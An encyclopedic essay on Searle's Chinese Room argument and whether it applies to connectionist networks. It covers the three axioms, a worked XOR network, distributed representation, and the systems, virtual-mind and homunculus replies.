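# Connectionist networks and the Chinese Room argument

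## The Chinese Room argument and what a connectionist network is

The Chinese Room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that a computer cannot come to understand a language, or have any other mental state, merely by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980, and philosophers and computer scientists have been answering it since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, well over a hundred articles on the argument had appeared by the mid-1990s.

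Searle had in mind programs that were lists of explicit instructions, which a computer carries out one after another. A connectionist network, or neural network, instead consists of many simple units with weighted connections between them. It has no central processor, and its behaviour depends on the weights. Some philosophers hold that, because of this difference, the argument does not apply to networks, but Searle held that it still does.

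### Searle's room

The Chinese Room argument was first aimed at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) illustrates them with a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Any human reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants, which they used to fill in what the story left out. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle set out to show that the programs supported neither claim.

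Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked on the principles in question. He imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and to him the characters are squiggles that he might not be able to tell from Japanese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English. Going entirely by the characters' shapes, he follows the rules to match characters in one batch with characters in another, and hands characters back in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the English rules a program and his output answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

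In a part of the experiment that retellings often omit, the same people also pass in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese, even though he has everything that a program could give him for answering in Chinese. Searle argues that if running the program does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it cannot give a computer one either, since the computer has nothing that he lacks.

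Searle is more cautious about the claim that such programs explain human understanding. He admits he has not disproved that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation of the same kind. He says only that nobody has offered a reason to believe that it is.

Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He reads French less well than English and German less well than French. But his argument needs only a clear case of no understanding, and he thinks the computer is one. He also thinks the details of Schank's work don't matter, because a person could follow any program by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing had already described a "paper machine" for chess in 1948, whose human operator did not need to know the game. The most common objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole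 system understands Chinese even though he does not.

### Strong AI, weak AI and the three axioms

Searle named two views of computer models of the mind. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful for modelling minds, much as they are for modelling the weather. It does not imply that the models have minds, and Searle had no objection to it. Strong AI is the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind.

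The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* points out that Searle sometimes uses "strong AI" for the claim that computers really do think and sometimes for the claim that thinking is nothing but computation. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because thinking might involve more than computation and some computers might have whatever else it requires. The later statements of the argument make it fairly clear that Searle objects to the idea that thinking is nothing more than running the right program, so that a computer running it *must* be thinking.

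The clearest of those statements is *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, which Searle published in *Scientific American* in January 1990. In this version, the room contains baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book. Someone passes in characters that mean "What's your favorite color?", and the man follows the book to hand back characters that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green. He understands neither the question nor his answer. Searle then sets out the argument as three premises, which he calls axioms, and a conclusion.

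- **Axiom 1.** Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. *Syntax* here covers the formal properties of symbols, such as their shape and order, by which a program handles them. A rule for one of Turing's early machines might be: print a 0, move one square to the left, erase a 1. Such a rule contains nothing about what the 0 stands for, or about what the machine is made of.
- **Axiom 2.** Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. *Semantics* is meaning: what a symbol or a thought is about. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, certain words go through his head, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.
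- **Axiom 3.** Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. The room is there to support this axiom. The man has all the syntax anyone could ask for and still has no idea what the characters mean.
- **Conclusion 1.** Programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

If running a program were enough for a mind, it would also be enough for semantics, because minds have semantics. But a program contributes only syntax, and syntax is not enough for semantics. A critic must either reject a premise or show that the conclusion, though true, does not apply to the machine in dispute. The second option is open because the phrase "by itself" limits Searle's conclusion to what the program contributes, leaving aside anything the physical machine running it may add.

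The status of Axiom 3 is uncertain even in Searle's own text. He says the room demonstrated it, but also that at one level it is true by definition. If it is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, but if it depends on the room, it is only as secure as our judgement about what happens inside.

### Intrinsic and derived meaning

An obvious complaint is that the characters in the room are not meaningless at all. They are Chinese, and anyone who reads Chinese can read them. Searle's answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, rests on a distinction between two ways of having meaning. The words on a page have *derived* meaning: they are about something because people use and interpret them that way. A thought has *intrinsic* meaning, which belongs to it without anyone interpreting it. A thirsty woman's thought of water is about water whether or not anybody else ever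 learns of it. The distinction is part of Searle's wider theory of language, in which, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* puts it, the derived intentionality of words has its ground in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. ("Intentionality" is the philosophers' term for being about something.)

Searle uses an example to show that the symbols in the room have only derived meaning. The man gets bored and decides to treat the characters as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads the same shuffling as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the room has changed, and nothing about the symbols favours Chinese conversation over chess or share prices. Only the programmers' intentions do, and those are outside the room. "Semantics" in the axioms has to mean intrinsic meaning, because nobody disputes that a computer's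 output has derived meaning.

### What Searle allows

Searle holds that machines can think, though readers often take him to deny it. In 1980 he wrote that they obviously can, since he regards human beings as such machines. He said an artefact could think too, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He allowed that other chemistry might also work, and that Martians might have minds made of different stuff. In 1990 he added silicon chips and vacuum tubes to the possibilities and described the matter as "up for grabs". He even accepts that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that the brain thinks and, at some level of description, runs any number of programs.

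Searle holds that anything that thinks must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. "Causal powers" is his term for whatever physical capacities of the brain produce mental states, and he does not claim to know what they are. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs a program. A silicon network that understood Chinese would therefore refute him only if it understood Chinese because of the computation it carried out.

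### How a connectionist network works

The standard general description of these systems comes from Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland (1986), in *A General Framework for Parallel Distributed Processing*. The basic part is the unit. At any moment a unit has an activation, which is just a number, and in the simplest networks the number is either 1 (the unit is on, or "fires") or 0 (it is off). Units affect one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number, and the activation of the sending unit counts in proportion to that weight. The receiving unit adds up everything that arrives. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, then the total input to unit $i$ is

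$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j$$

A simple unit also has a threshold. It fires if its total input is greater than the threshold and stays off otherwise. A connection with a positive weight therefore pushes the receiving unit towards firing, and one with a negative weight holds it back.

Input units receive their activations from outside the network, and output units send theirs outside it. Any units in between are called hidden units because they have no direct connection to anything outside the network. Designers often arrange the units in layers, so that a pattern of activation on the input layer produces a pattern on the hidden layer, which produces a pattern on the output layer.

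For example, a very small network can detect when *exactly one* of two inputs is on. Two hidden units, A and B, each receive both inputs through connections of weight +1. A has a threshold of 0.5, so it fires if at least one input is on. B has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both are. The output unit receives A through a weight of +1 and B through a weight of −1. Its threshold is 0.5, so it fires only when A is on and B is off.

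| Input 1 | Input 2 | Total into A and into B | A | B | Total into output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

With both inputs off, the hidden units receive nothing and the output unit stays off. With either input on alone, each hidden unit receives 1, which is enough to fire A but not B, so the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both inputs on, each hidden unit receives 2 and fires. B's negative connection then cancels A's positive one, so the output unit receives 0 and stays off.

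The network needs its hidden units because no single threshold unit can do this task. Such a unit would have two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a threshold $\theta$. To fire when only one input is on, it needs $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs $\theta \geq 0$, so $2\theta \geq \theta$. Therefore $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, and the unit fires when both inputs are on, when it should stay off. Rumelhart and colleagues use the same task, with a differently wired network, to show what a layer of hidden units adds.

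### The same task on a stored-program computer

An ordinary computer has a processor and a memory that holds a list of instructions. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next. To find out whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it might read the first input and store it, read the second and add it to the first, then print 1 if the total is 1 and 0 otherwise. In Searle's room, the man does the processor's job, the rule book is the program, and the baskets hold the data.

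The small network contains no such list. No part of it fetches anything, and A and B can compute their sums at the same time. Rumelhart and colleagues write of such systems in general, "There is no executive or other overseer." The network's behavior depends on its weights. Changing the −1 to 0 makes the same units indicate whether *at least* one input is on.

The two machines are organised differently, but they give identical answers for this task. Rumelhart and colleagues note that virtually any computing device, serial or parallel, fits their formal description. They set their own models apart by adding constraints drawn from beliefs about the brain and the nature of mental processes.

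### Training and distributed representation

In the example a person picked the weights, but in larger networks a training procedure finds them. The simplest version, for a single layer of threshold units, gives the network an input and compares each output unit with the correct answer. If a unit stayed off when it should have fired, the procedure slightly raises the weights on its active connections. If the unit fired when it should have stayed off, the procedure lowers those weights. If the unit was right, the weights stay the same. A theorem guarantees that this procedure will find suitable weights whenever they exist, but no weights allow a single layer to compute "exactly one".

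Training a network with hidden units requires a way to work out how much each hidden connection contributed to the error. The 1986 volume offered one, the "generalized delta rule", now usually called backpropagation. It requires units whose activation rises smoothly with their input, so trained networks generally have graded activations rather than the on-or-off activations in the example. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland explain that one can train a network to compute a function that nobody can write down, as long as there are enough examples of the right inputs and outputs.

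Training also tends to change how a network represents things. In the example, each hidden unit has a meaning that can be stated in a few words, such as "at least one input is on" for A. In many trained networks, no single unit has such a simple meaning, and a thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, called a *distributed representation*.

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton give a simple example in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the same volume. Four units hold a pattern for the look of a rose and four others hold a pattern for its smell, each a mix of +1s and −1s. Every "sight" unit connects to every "smell" unit, which makes sixteen connections, each with a weight of +0.25 or −0.25. The learning rule adjusts each weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. After some practice, the look of the rose alone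 produces the pattern for its smell, because each smell unit receives either four inputs of +0.25 or four of −0.25, which add up to +1 or −1. If one sight unit is silenced, the smell units reach only +0.75 or −0.75, so the right pattern still appears, but slightly more weakly.

The same sixteen connections can then learn the look and smell of a steak. The new weights add to the old ones, and because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated, neither association disturbs the other. No one could now separate the connections that hold the rose from those that hold the steak. The network stores no copy of either pattern, only connection strengths that recreate each one when the right input arrives.

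### How networks came into the dispute

When Searle made the argument in 1980, he considered something close to a network, a program that simulates the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, perhaps with many processes running in parallel. He dismissed it, but few people then were offering network models as theories of thought. That changed in 1986 with the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Rogers and McClelland wrote in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* (2014) that the work "introduced the use of neural network models as vehicles for understanding cognition".

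McClelland and colleagues had their own doubts about scripts like Schank's. They give the example of a child's birthday party at a restaurant. People know about birthday parties and about restaurants, and they can imagine the combination without a ready-made script for it. McClelland and colleagues noted that getting scripts to combine in this way had proved very hard. The connectionists were therefore objecting to much the same programs as Searle, but they objected that the programs were poor models of thought and did not suggest that computation was the wrong way to explain thought.

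*Scientific American* published both lines of criticism in January 1990. Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but held that his argument does not apply to connectionist networks. Searle replied that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, and that connectionist programs usually ran on serial machines. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who act out the units and connections of a network without knowing any Chinese.

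The dispute now concerns the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people talk to. The language models behind them are connectionist networks with enormous numbers of weights, trained on text. Because these models run on digital chips, each can be described both as a network and as a computer running a program that calculates what the network's units would do.

### Which premise fails?

Axiom 2 is about human minds, so no fact about networks could make it false. Axiom 1 is easier to challenge because it is about programs, and a network has weights where a program has instructions. Churchland and Churchland argue that manipulating symbols by rules is at most a skill that a network may or may not learn, not its basic way of working. For Searle this is irrelevant, since adding up weighted activations is as formal as matching characters by shape.

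Churchland and Churchland refuse to grant Axiom 3. They allow that it may be true, but hold that Searle is in no position to know that it is. They think it is so close to his conclusion that assuming it begs the question against researchers who think the right manipulation of symbols could produce a mind. Distributed representation may give a connectionist another reason to doubt the axiom, because the rules apply to the activations of single units, while whatever has meaning is a pattern across many of them. Even if all three axioms hold, the argument may not apply to a network made of real physical units, because its conclusion is about programs by themselves.

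If a connectionist network answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does, is it doing something that isn't purely formal, can purely formal processing suffice for intrinsic meaning, or is neither true?

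## The systems reply and the whole network

Searle gives the man in the room a large ledger containing the rules, plenty of scratch paper and pencils, and "data banks" of Chinese characters. According to the systems reply, the man together with all these things understands Chinese, and he is only the part that carries out the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Ned Block, Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor among the many who have made this reply. In Georges Rey's version, the man is just the system's central processor.

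A connectionist network has no central processor, so the connectionist form of the systems reply compares the man to a single neuron. A neuron responds to the signals that reach it, and nobody expects it to understand the conversation. Churchland and Churchland wrote that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." The comparison is not exact if one man runs the whole network, because he then does the work of every unit in turn, but at any moment he has only one unit's inputs and weights in front of him.

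The connectionist form also differs in where it places the system's knowledge. In Schank's restaurant script, a person who knew the notation could find the entry about paying the bill, but a trained network has no such entry. Copeland (1993) points out in *The curious case of the Chinese gym* that every connection helps to store everything the network has learned. The same sixteen weights, for example, held both the rose and the steak. No separate part of the network looks up the weights.

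Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 account of these networks, was asked in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022) how a network recognises a handwritten digit. He answered that it has "a whole bunch of weights" and that the answer comes out when the input has gone through them. In a network that rewrites sentences, he said, symbols appear only at the input and the output, and everything in between is vectors, or lists of numbers.

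A man who went through the weights one at a time would therefore find nothing about hamburgers, whether or not the network as a whole understood what a hamburger is. So his ignorance is poor evidence about the network's understanding.

### Two different claims

People who give the systems reply often conflate two claims. The first is that the whole system understands Chinese. The second, weaker claim is that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. Someone who doubts that any machine will ever understand anything can still accept the second claim, because it concerns only what follows from Searle's story.

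Searle's main complaint is that the systems reply begs the question. He argues that the only ground for saying the system understands is that it has the right inputs and outputs and a program connecting them, but the room was supposed to test whether those are enough. He adds that his stomach also processes information and runs any number of programs at some level of description, so his critics will have trouble explaining why it doesn't understand anything. They might say that the stomach takes in food, whereas the room takes in information. Searle replies that the characters carry information only for the people outside, who could interpret his digestion as information too.

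This is a fair complaint against anyone who says that the system understands and offers only its answers as evidence. Hinton comes close to that position. In the AIhub interview, he says that if a network can draw a hamster in a red hat on request, this is "pretty definitive evidence" that it has understood. He also says that we come to trust a digit recogniser the way we come to trust a person, by watching it get digits right rather than by looking inside it. Searle rejects correct performance as the standard for understanding.

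The complaint does not apply to the weaker claim, which does not attribute understanding to anything. To answer that claim, Searle has to show that if the man does not understand Chinese, neither does the system.

### Memorising the network

Searle tries to show this by having the man memorise the ledger and the data banks and do all the calculations in his head. The man can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him."

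Searle says he is slightly embarrassed to give even this answer, since he finds it absurd that a man who knows no Chinese could understand it in conjunction with bits of paper. In a letter that Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that all the paper in the world adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that this misunderstands the systems reply, which attributes abilities to the larger system itself and no new powers to the man.

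Searle extends this argument to a simulated brain, saying that the man could, in principle, do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. With a connectionist network, he would have to memorise every weight and work out every unit's activation in his head. The small network that detects when exactly one input is on has six weights and three thresholds, which anyone could learn in a minute. Hinton estimates that a network needs a few billion weights to translate moderately well between fifty languages. Reciting three billion weights at one a second would take about 95 years, and the man would have to use them repeatedly during a conversation. Searle's argument depends on whether a man who did this would understand Chinese, not on whether anyone could do it.

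Memorising a weight is different from having one. The man might know that the weight from one numbered unit to another is −0.31, and multiply by that number whenever the first unit is active, but he wouldn't have a connection of that strength between two of his own neurons. If training had changed his synapses in the right way, he would have learned Chinese. A connectionist can therefore say that the man has memorised a description of the network's knowledge without acquiring the knowledge, so it is no surprise that he can't understand the characters. Searle could accept this but reply that a computer also only calculates with the numbers, and ask why that should be enough for the computer if it isn't enough for the man.

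Searle also considers defending the systems reply by saying that the man may now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, which have little to do with each other. He answers that the two are nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another. He describes the Chinese subsystem as part of the English one, because the man runs it by following rules in English.

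### Can a part do what the whole cannot?

Copeland separates the original argument from the memorising version and finds a different fault in each. In the original, Searle moves from "the man does not come to understand Chinese by manipulating the symbols" to "the system does not come to understand Chinese by manipulating the symbols". This is invalid because the premise is about the man and the conclusion is about the system. Similarly, a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. Copeland stresses that he is not claiming that the system understands. He thinks Searle's conclusion is true of Schank's program and objects only to the argument for it.

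Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a similar example of Copeland's, in which an organisation has taxable assets that its clerk lacks. He says that the law sets up companies to stand in for individuals, and that nothing similar applies to the room. But Copeland needs only one counterexample to this form of inference, and it doesn't have to resemble the room in other ways. Damper also thinks that Copeland's point is hardly new, because the systems reply can itself mean only that the understanding *could* belong to the whole. That objection concerns who should get credit for the weaker claim, and doesn't support Searle's inference.

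The memorising version is valid, but only with an extra premise:

1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the man.
3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

Searle gives no argument for the third premise, and Copeland offers a counterexample to it. Copeland imagines AI researchers connecting a man's brain to a keyboard and a screen. They imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and the future. The man sees the formulas on the screen but doesn't understand them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

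Copeland thinks Searle cannot say that the captive is able to prove theorems but doesn't realise it, because the captive would sincerely deny it. If his denial doesn't count, neither does the denial of the man who has memorised the Chinese program, and Searle's whole argument relies on believing that man.

A defender of the principle could also apply it only to understanding and similar mental abilities. Copeland answers with a stranger case, in which the researchers get the captive's liver to work like a brain and connect it directly to the outside world. This would provide counterexamples for every kind of mental ability. He adds that Searle can't object that only whole people understand things, because Searle is willing to say that his brain understands English, just as his stomach digests pizza.

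Damper finds the kidnapping story "wildly imaginative and totally implausible", and Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defends Searle on this point, dismisses such stories as "heroics". But Searle is in a weak position to object, because his own example of a man who memorises a program for conversing in Chinese is also implausible. Copeland gives a more ordinary example in a 2002 paper, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, but most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve a tensor equation if they tried. The third premise is therefore false as a general principle.

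The theorem-proving case doesn't quite show that the premise is false of *understanding*. Searle could say that the patch of cortex proves theorems only in the sense in which a pocket calculator adds. It outputs the right formulas, and other people interpret them. If so, a part of the captive produces answers that he can't, but nothing in him understands tense logic.

A variation on the liver case can close this gap. Suppose surgeons implant a native Chinese speaker's living brain in the man's abdomen. Searle believes that living brains have the causal powers that produce understanding, so he would have to agree that the implanted brain understands Chinese, even though it is now part of a man who does not. The principle therefore fails for understanding as well, even on Searle's view of what understanding requires.

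Searle still has a better argument, which is that a memorised program, unlike a second brain, adds no new causal powers. In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he argues roughly that if the man has no way to get from the syntax to the semantics, the room has none either, because it has no additional way of duplicating what a Chinese speaker's brain does. This version doesn't need the principle about parts and wholes, but it does assume that organising formal operations into a larger system can't supply meaning. That assumption is very close to Axiom 3, that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. Memorising the program was meant to support that axiom, so the argument can't also assume it.

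### The virtual mind reply

Some critics deny that the man becomes the system when he memorises it. They think the result would be more like multiple personality, with two people sharing one head. This is the virtual mind reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that Chinese would be understood by a new agent that the running program creates, rather than by the whole system, as in the systems reply. One games console can similarly run several characters with different personalities.

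The philosopher David Cole supports this reply by considering what the room would be asked. Schank's programs answered only questions about restaurants, but a convincing Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories, beliefs and tastes wouldn't influence them. Cole also imagines one program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, where the Korean answers express different beliefs and deny any knowledge of Chinese. Any understanding here would seem to belong to two minds, neither of which could be the man's.

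Cole concludes only that if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not Searle's, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not rule it out. The example does not show that the program creates such a mind, since even fictional characters have beliefs that differ from their author's.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis and Harnad argued over this point in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). Perlis argues that Searle, having memorised the program, does the low-level work that produces a Chinese-speaking mind, just as Searle's neurons do the low-level work that produces his own. A person could likewise follow rules about pixels and motors that amounted to brilliant chess without knowing that a game was going on. On this view, if computation produces minds, we should expect Searle not to understand Chinese, so his report that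 he doesn't is no evidence against the thesis.

Harnad denies that there would be any chess, because chess needs a player. To him, a "virtual mind" is only a set of symbols that people can systematically interpret *as if* it had a mind, and treating it as a real one is like treating a simulated fire as a real fire. He accepts that when Searle says nobody and nothing else in him understands Chinese, this is a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof. But Harnad thinks it is a good judgement, because nobody has any reason to believe that memorising a lot of symbols and rules would give a man a second personality.

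Perlis replies that he meant to show only that Searle hasn't ruled out a second mind, not that there is one. He is right that Searle hasn't, and Harnad concedes this in his own account of the argument. But Harnad is also right that a possibility nobody has ruled out may still be very unlikely. How unlikely it seems depends on whether one already thinks computation could produce a mind, so people who disagree about that will judge the case of the man outdoors differently.

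Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist in the symposium, instead denies that the man is running the program. Hayes says that a programmer who goes through code by hand to find a mistake is simulating the computer, because the code doesn't cause the programmer's behaviour the way it causes the machine's. He says the same is true of the man, who can decide to have a nap. Block disagrees, and says that choosing to obey a set of rules is one way to become a mechanism that follows them. Harnad adds that whether something counts as running a program shouldn't depend on whether it has thoughts while doing so.

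Hayes admits that his definition is not yet exact. He wants a definition because computation is supposed to explain how a purely physical machine could have a mind, and the explanation is no use if one of the machine's working parts already has one. He holds that a program is running only when a physical mechanism goes from one state to the next because of how it is built. If so, a running program is always a causal process, which bears on Searle's last objection to the systems reply.

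### Liquid water, neurons and programs

Searle thinks that any plausibility the systems reply has comes from a mistaken analogy. He accepts that the behaviour of many neurons can make a brain conscious although no single neuron is conscious, just as the behaviour of many molecules makes water liquid although no single molecule is liquid. The mistake, in his view, is to extend this to programs and suppose that many steps together might understand Chinese although no single step does.

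In his 1993 paper, Searle argues that the comparison fails because the molecules and the neurons *cause* the higher-level feature. Strong AI instead says that running the right program *constitutes* understanding, so that there is nothing more to understanding than that. Searle adds that the program couldn't cause understanding either, because the symbols in a running program have no causal powers beyond those of whatever is running it. In 1980 he had allowed a formal program only the power to produce its next stage when the machine is running.

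Michael Shaffer's defence of the systems reply in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) depends on this distinction. He agrees with Searle that the usual versions of the reply beg the question by asserting that the man or the room understands Chinese, but he argues that the reply need only claim that understanding *could* arise from syntax. He describes a possible world much like ours whose laws of nature allow meaning to emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. Nothing in Searle's story rules out such a world, and it might even be our own. Shaffer points out that emergent properties, such as liquidity, are common.

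Searle can use his distinction to answer Shaffer. If meaning emerges only because of a special law of nature, then syntax produces it only with the help of that law, and the program doesn't constitute a mind. But this answer would count only against strong AI as Searle defines it. In Shaffer's world, a network with the right organisation would still understand Chinese, and anyone who built one would have what most people in AI wanted.

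The best reply to Searle is that an *implemented* program is a causal process too. A program printed on paper does nothing, but when a machine runs it, each physical state causes the next in the pattern the program describes. In a network built from physical units, a weight is a real feature of a connection and affects what the network does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that programs are not pure syntax because they make machines do things, and that their causal consequences give them "a toehold in semantics".

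Harnad, who otherwise sides with Searle against the systems reply, accepts part of this. In a response printed with Searle's paper, he writes that there is of course a causal connection between a machine's hardware and the software it is running, but he thinks it is the wrong kind of connection to produce a mind. This objection is about which causes matter, and it concedes that programs have a causal side. Damper reports that John Haugeland regards serious AI as "a theoretical proposal as to the genus of the requisite causal powers". On Haugeland's reading, AI researchers agree with Searle that a mind needs the right causal powers, and they propose that it gets them from the way its states cause one another.

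Hinton's view of his own brain fits this proposal. He says that if someone replaced each of his neurons with a piece of silicon that behaved exactly the same way, he would still be Geoff Hinton.

The liquidity of water has no powers beyond those of the molecules, but it is still real. So it doesn't help Searle to say that a running program has no powers beyond those of the hardware. Searle says the molecules *cause* the liquidity, but being liquid may consist in nothing more than having molecules that move past one another in a certain way. If so, that movement constitutes the liquidity rather than causing it, and the comparison with strong AI is closer than he allows.

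None of this shows that the right pattern of causes is enough for understanding. Water is liquid because of the particular forces between its molecules, and a hall full of people who moved around like water molecules wouldn't be wet. Understanding may similarly depend on what neurons are made of. But Searle would need evidence about neurons to show that, and the distinction between causing and constituting doesn't provide any.

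## Networks without a homunculus

A homunculus is a supposed inner agent who reads, interprets or directs what goes on in a system. Searle's room has one, since the man reads the rules and carries them out, but a connectionist network has only units and connections. A connectionist could therefore argue:

1. In the room, one agent carries out every step of the program.
2. The verdict that nothing there understands Chinese rests on that agent's report that he doesn't.
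3. A connectionist network contains no such agent.
4. Therefore the verdict does not carry over to a connectionist network.

People who give the systems reply accept the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that this shows the whole room doesn't understand it. The objection here is that a network contains no one who could give such a report.

### A processor is not an agent either

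The first premise is true of the room as Searle describes it. In Scientific American (1990), he presented the story as a refutation of strong AI that people can try for themselves. That makes sense only if a person can take the machine's place and then report what they understood.

The third premise is also true, but it is equally true of the computer that ran Schank's programs. A processor's circuits change state when it fetches an instruction, but it doesn't read the instruction or have a view about whether it knows Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden pointed out in 1988 that the man is a conscious agent and a processor is not, so anyone who takes the man's point of view will naturally miss the larger picture.

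Searle himself draws the same contrast in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), where he compares a person working through a calculation by hand with a machine running the same algorithm. The person consciously follows the rules, which explains what he does. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all", although its designers built it to behave as if it were.

So the man is an addition to the classical machine, which has no inner agent of its own. If lacking an inner agent were enough to protect a system from Searle's argument, Schank's programs would also be protected when run on a computer. The Churchlands couldn't accept that, because they agreed with Searle about rule-following programs and thought that networks were different. They needed a difference other than the missing homunculus.

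In a 1991 exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor argued that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes its effect, with nobody in between. By that definition the man in the Chinese Room isn't running the program, so his ignorance of Chinese has no bearing on machines that are. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received, since it implies that a man who sets out to follow a program's steps thereby fails to follow them. David Chalmers reaches a similar result without a special definition. He calls the man a "demon" who merely helps the causes along, and whose consciousness has no bearing on what the system is like.

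A classical computer still differs from a network in that its every step goes through the processor, so a person can take over that one job. No unit in a network has such a job, so before one person can run the network, someone must add a procedure for visiting the units in turn. Whether this difference matters depends on why Searle put a person in the room.

### The man as a witness

Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, at first thought the argument trivial. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) asked whether someone could go through every step of a complete simulation of a mind without coming to understand anything. He called the question interesting but not especially critical, though he later decided that it was the heart of the argument.

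In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) starts from the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another being's mental states, so we infer them from its behaviour and from how much it resembles us. We could check directly only by becoming the other being, which is normally impossible. Harnad thinks that strong AI creates a single exception. If understanding Chinese is nothing more than running the right program, then it makes no difference what runs it, and either everything that runs the program understands Chinese or nothing does. A person can run the program too, and he knows without inference that he doesn't understand Chinese, so nothing else can understand it merely by running that program. Harnad calls this exception "Searle's Periscope".

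On this reading, the man is a second machine running the same program as the computer, and does not represent its processor or any other part of it. This is why Harnad prefers the version in which the man memorises everything and becomes the whole system. It doesn't matter whether the computer has an agent inside it.

The same reasoning applies to a network if its understanding is supposed to consist in what it computes. A person who computed all the same activations would then have to understand Chinese as well. The connectionist's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even though a network has no homunculus. Harnad does think the argument fails against systems that rely on something besides computation, because no person could be the whole of such a system, but this doesn't exempt a computer that merely has no one inside it.

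In 1989, Harnad thought connectionist algorithms had some protection from the Chinese Room argument because they were not merely symbolic. But he saw little evidence for connectionism beyond a few demonstrations on toy problems, and he asked for dramatic results on full-sized problems that were hard for symbolic AI. Networks have since produced such results, but the results don't settle whether a person could, by calculating, do everything a network does.

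Harnad accepts that his reading works only if understanding is conscious. Otherwise the man might understand Chinese unconsciously and sincerely deny it. Harnad replies that an unconscious state can count as mental only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and then only briefly. Someone who can't recall a phone number may find that his fingers can still dial it, and we might say that he knows the number. But if he exchanged letters with a pen-pal all his life without knowing what any of them meant, we would not say that he understood the language.

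The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that makes this harder to accept. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Your experience doesn't match the question you answered correctly, and it isn't clear that the experience should decide what you understood. Other people taught you the language by responding to what you said, without access to your experiences.

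### Searle's own view of the man

Searle does not think that the man's role as a witness is very important. In his 1993 paper, he agrees with Harnad that making the man the whole system avoids the problem of other minds, but says this is "not the most important feature" of the room. He thinks it matters more that the man fails to understand because syntax is not enough for semantics.

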